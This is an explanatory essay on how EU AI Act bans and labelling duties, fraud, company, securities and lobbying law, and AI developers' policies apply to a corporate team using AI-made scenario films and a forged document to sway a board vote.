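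The EU's ban on manipulative AI can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate anyone, and even when the target knows about the technique but can't resist it, so concealment isn't essential. But the European Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", and an AI system that appeals to emotion falls outside the ban if it is transparent and its information is accurate. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators weigh how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

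Version B is almost certainly not covered, because it is honestly labelled and, if its facts are right, it is permitted persuasion. The unfair part is the immediate vote, which the company arranged without using AI.

Version D is a more borderline case. Exploiting a psychological weakness is what the Commission means by a manipulative technique. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Commission as saying that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative". A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, so a fear of strikes wouldn't count. A regulator would also have to show that the bulletin changed the chair's vote, that her vote changed the outcome, and that somebody suffered significant harm as a result, which would be hard with a dozen directors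 in the room.

The team could get into more trouble for how it learned about the chair's fears than for the bulletin. Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, with some exceptions. Using such a system on recordings of her face or voice to find out what alarms her could break that rule. Having a model read the minutes for signs of worry probably wouldn't, since the rule is about biometric data. But that would still be processing personal data, which EU data protection law requires companies to do fairly, without surprising or misleading the person concerned. She could also demand a copy of the data the team holds on her. I suspect data protection law is the biggest legal risk for the makers of version D.

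Version C uses a deceptive technique by any reading, and forging a document to obtain €400 million could well distort a decision. It still might not break Article 5. If the ports were a good investment, the team would argue that its lie had harmed nobody, though the dockworkers who lost their jobs might say it had harmed them. The team could also argue that people carried out the deception and the AI system only wrote the text. If these arguments failed, the fine would probably fall on the company, and so on its shareholders, even though the team had deceived the company's own board. The law generally treats the employer, not individual staff, as the user of the system.

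The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves Article 5's ban on manipulation unchanged. It adds two bans to that article, on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. It also postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

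### Labelling duties behind closed doors

Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to disclose AI-made "deep fakes" and some AI-written text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interprets "deep fake" broadly. A deep fake can show a person or event that never existed, as long as it plausibly could have, and its maker need not intend to deceive anyone. The requirement also covers deep fakes made for an internal audience. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff.

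A bulletin dated 2032 may not count as a deep fake, because the test includes whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the audience its maker can foresee. A board that has come to see scenarios knows it is watching one. If the bulletin does count, the team might try to use the lighter rule for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, which only requires disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. The ordinary labelling rule applies to films that both inform and entertain, so the team can't safely rely on the lighter rule for a bulletin meant to inform a vote.

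None of this is a burden for versions A, B and D, which already carry a label. The label should appear in the film itself, and more than once if viewers may arrive late. That would also help when a director forwards the clip without its covering slide.

The labelling duty ought to cover the forged plan in Version C, but it doesn't. The rule for text covers only material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Documents inside an organisation don't count as published, and the Commission lists a consultant's written advice to a client as outside the rule. The forged plan therefore needs no label, even though an avatar that was unlikely to hurt anyone does. The team would have needed a label if it had faked a video of the rival's chief executive announcing the same plan.

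A published text is exempt from the disclosure duty if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Where the duty applies, it requires disclosing that AI was involved, but not that the events are invented or who paid for the content. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and national representatives on the AI Board have judged adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

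A regulator is unlikely to hear about a private showing unless somebody who was there complains. Anyone can complain, including a director who lost the vote.

### Older laws fit better

Fraud law is simpler to apply to version C because it doesn't depend on whether AI was used. In England, for example, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. A team whose bonuses depended on the ports would clearly be at risk of prosecution. A team that sincerely thought the ports would enrich the company would have a stronger defence, though its members would probably still lose their jobs.

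Company law deals with version B better than the AI Act does, because courts examine how directors decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had met for about two hours, relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and seen no written study of the price. Delaware soon let companies shield their directors from paying damages in such cases, so the threat is weaker than it was. German law still protects a business decision only if the directors could reasonably believe that they had adequate information. A director who votes straight after watching one film might struggle to justify that in court, so insisting on the delay is in her own interest.

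Securities law matters once an imagined future reaches investors. If the freight company showed them its bulletin to raise the €400 million, American law would forbid false statements of important facts, and omissions that made the rest misleading. Projections have some protection if they come with meaningful warnings, but these would have to address the ports, and a line calling the film fictional would not be enough. In the EU, people who publish investment recommendations must present them objectively and disclose their own interests and conflicts. A rule like that would have served readers of Citrini's memo better than any label about fiction or AI. The forged plan could also become market manipulation if it leaked and moved the rival's shares.

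Lobbying rules would apply if the company took its film to a minister instead, perhaps to get permission for the ports. Lobbyists on the EU's Transparency Register have to say whom they represent and must not obtain decisions dishonestly. American federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients and spending, and a separate law makes it a crime to knowingly give federal officials a materially false document. These rules would cover a hidden sponsor or a forged plan, but they would not cover a truthful film that shows only one future and frightens the minister. An official who wants protection from such a film has to use something like the six steps.

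### What AI developers forbid and test

The companies that supply the models also set rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. On paper, that covers versions C and D, but in practice a request for a moving letter from a fictional dockworker looks the same whether the letter is for version A or version D. A request for a rival's secret plan looks like an ordinary planning exercise, since companies often imagine what competitors might do. The deception happens later, when someone hands over the printout and says it leaked. If the team runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer can't even see the request.

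Developers also test for manipulation, but they look for much bigger dangers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that would call for extra precautions. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A film made for a dozen company directors would fall far short of that. The company's published experiments also tested conversations, not films or documents that a third party had chosen for their effect. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks in April 2025, leaving it to usage rules and other policies.

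A model could pass all these tests and still write the letter that misleads the board, and the developer does not know which 39 letters the team discarded.

### Marks inside the files

Article 50 also requires suppliers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. One common method attaches a signed record to the file that shows which tool made it and what edits followed, as in the Content Credentials standard. The other hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, as Google's SynthID does. A screenshot or a change of format can remove the attached record. The hidden signal is harder to remove, but finding it requires the right detector.

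Directors watching a film on a boardroom screen don't have the file, and most wouldn't think to test it. The Commission recognises this problem and doesn't let companies substitute a hidden mark for a visible label. A paper copy of the forged plan carries no file record. The company secretary could ask for the original files before the meeting and check them in minutes. A missing mark would prove little, though, because the team might have used an older tool or retyped the text.

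Finding a mark wouldn't prove much either. Companies now write genuine plans with AI, so a real leak from the rival might carry the same mark as a forgery. The directors would learn more by asking the team who gave them the document and how that person got it, then having the company's lawyers check the answer. They need to do this even if they believe the plan is real, because using a competitor's stolen secrets can be illegal.
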